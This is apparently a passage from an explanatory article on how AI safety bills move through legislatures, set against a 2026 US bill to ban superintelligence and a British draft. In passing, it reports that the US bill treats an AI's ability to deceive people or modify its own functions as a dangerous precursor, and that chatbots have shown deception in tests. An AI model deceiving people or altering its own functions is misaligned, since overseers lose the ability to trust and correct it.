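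MPs improved the bill at committee stage by removing a section that might have punished companies twice for the same conduct. They also refused to let ministers change the revenue threshold freely, because the threshold determined who could commit an offence. The powers that Sobel's draft gives ministers would benefit from the same scrutiny. The best time to start an AI safety bill in New Zealand would be soon after an election, when up to three years of the parliamentary term remain.

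### Israel and the United States

Individual members play a much larger part in lawmaking in Israel. Dixon and Griffiths cite research that found that members' bills made up over 40% of the bills enacted by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in 2019–20. Even so, most members' bills fail, as members introduce thousands of them. The period was unusual, since three elections within a year left little time for the government's own programme.

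In Israel, a committee of ministers decides whether the coalition will support each member's bill, and coalition members normally vote accordingly. An Israeli backbencher is more likely than a British one to get an idea into law, but usually still needs the government to agree.

In the United States, ministers do not sit in Congress, so a member has to introduce every bill, including those the president wants. A bill first goes to a committee, whose chair can ignore it, and the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills reach the floor for debate. Only a few per cent of bills become law.

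Members of the US House of Representatives can overrule their leaders with a discharge petition, which brings a bill out of committee if 218 of the 435 members sign it. They used one in November 2025 to force a vote on releasing government files about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. British MPs need far fewer supporters, only 100 votes, to close a debate, but those supporters must all attend on the same Friday, while House members can sign a petition over several weeks.

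The American counterpart to Sobel's bill has had to start from this position. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who works with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition across different fields or could destroy humanity;
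- a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions;
- a pause in developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- a duty on companies to submit plans before they develop a system, and to get approval before they release it to the public;
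- work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The American bill's penalty would be up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). ControlAI's British draft sets a maximum of life in prison, but the American bill would affect companies sooner. Sobel's draft has no general pause, and it leaves enforcement to the Home Secretary instead of creating a department. The American bill's list of precursors also includes the ability to deceive people, which existing chatbots have shown in tests, whereas the British draft counts only skills that a system can use largely by itself.

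An American ban would matter more than a British one because several of the leading AI companies are American, but it would face stronger opposition. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to international control of AI. He could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

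Even some campaigners for AI safety withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. British ministers make much the same objection to acting alone, although Britain has far less influence over how companies build AI.

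A narrower bill that does not ban a technology outright might attract more support. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to require developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems to a government testing programme before release. Even with a sponsor from each party, the bill depended on a committee chair and the Senate's leaders to give it time, and most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome determined opposition.

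Sanders and Casar did not have to win a ballot or wait for a particular Friday, but they have much less time than Sobel. Their bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
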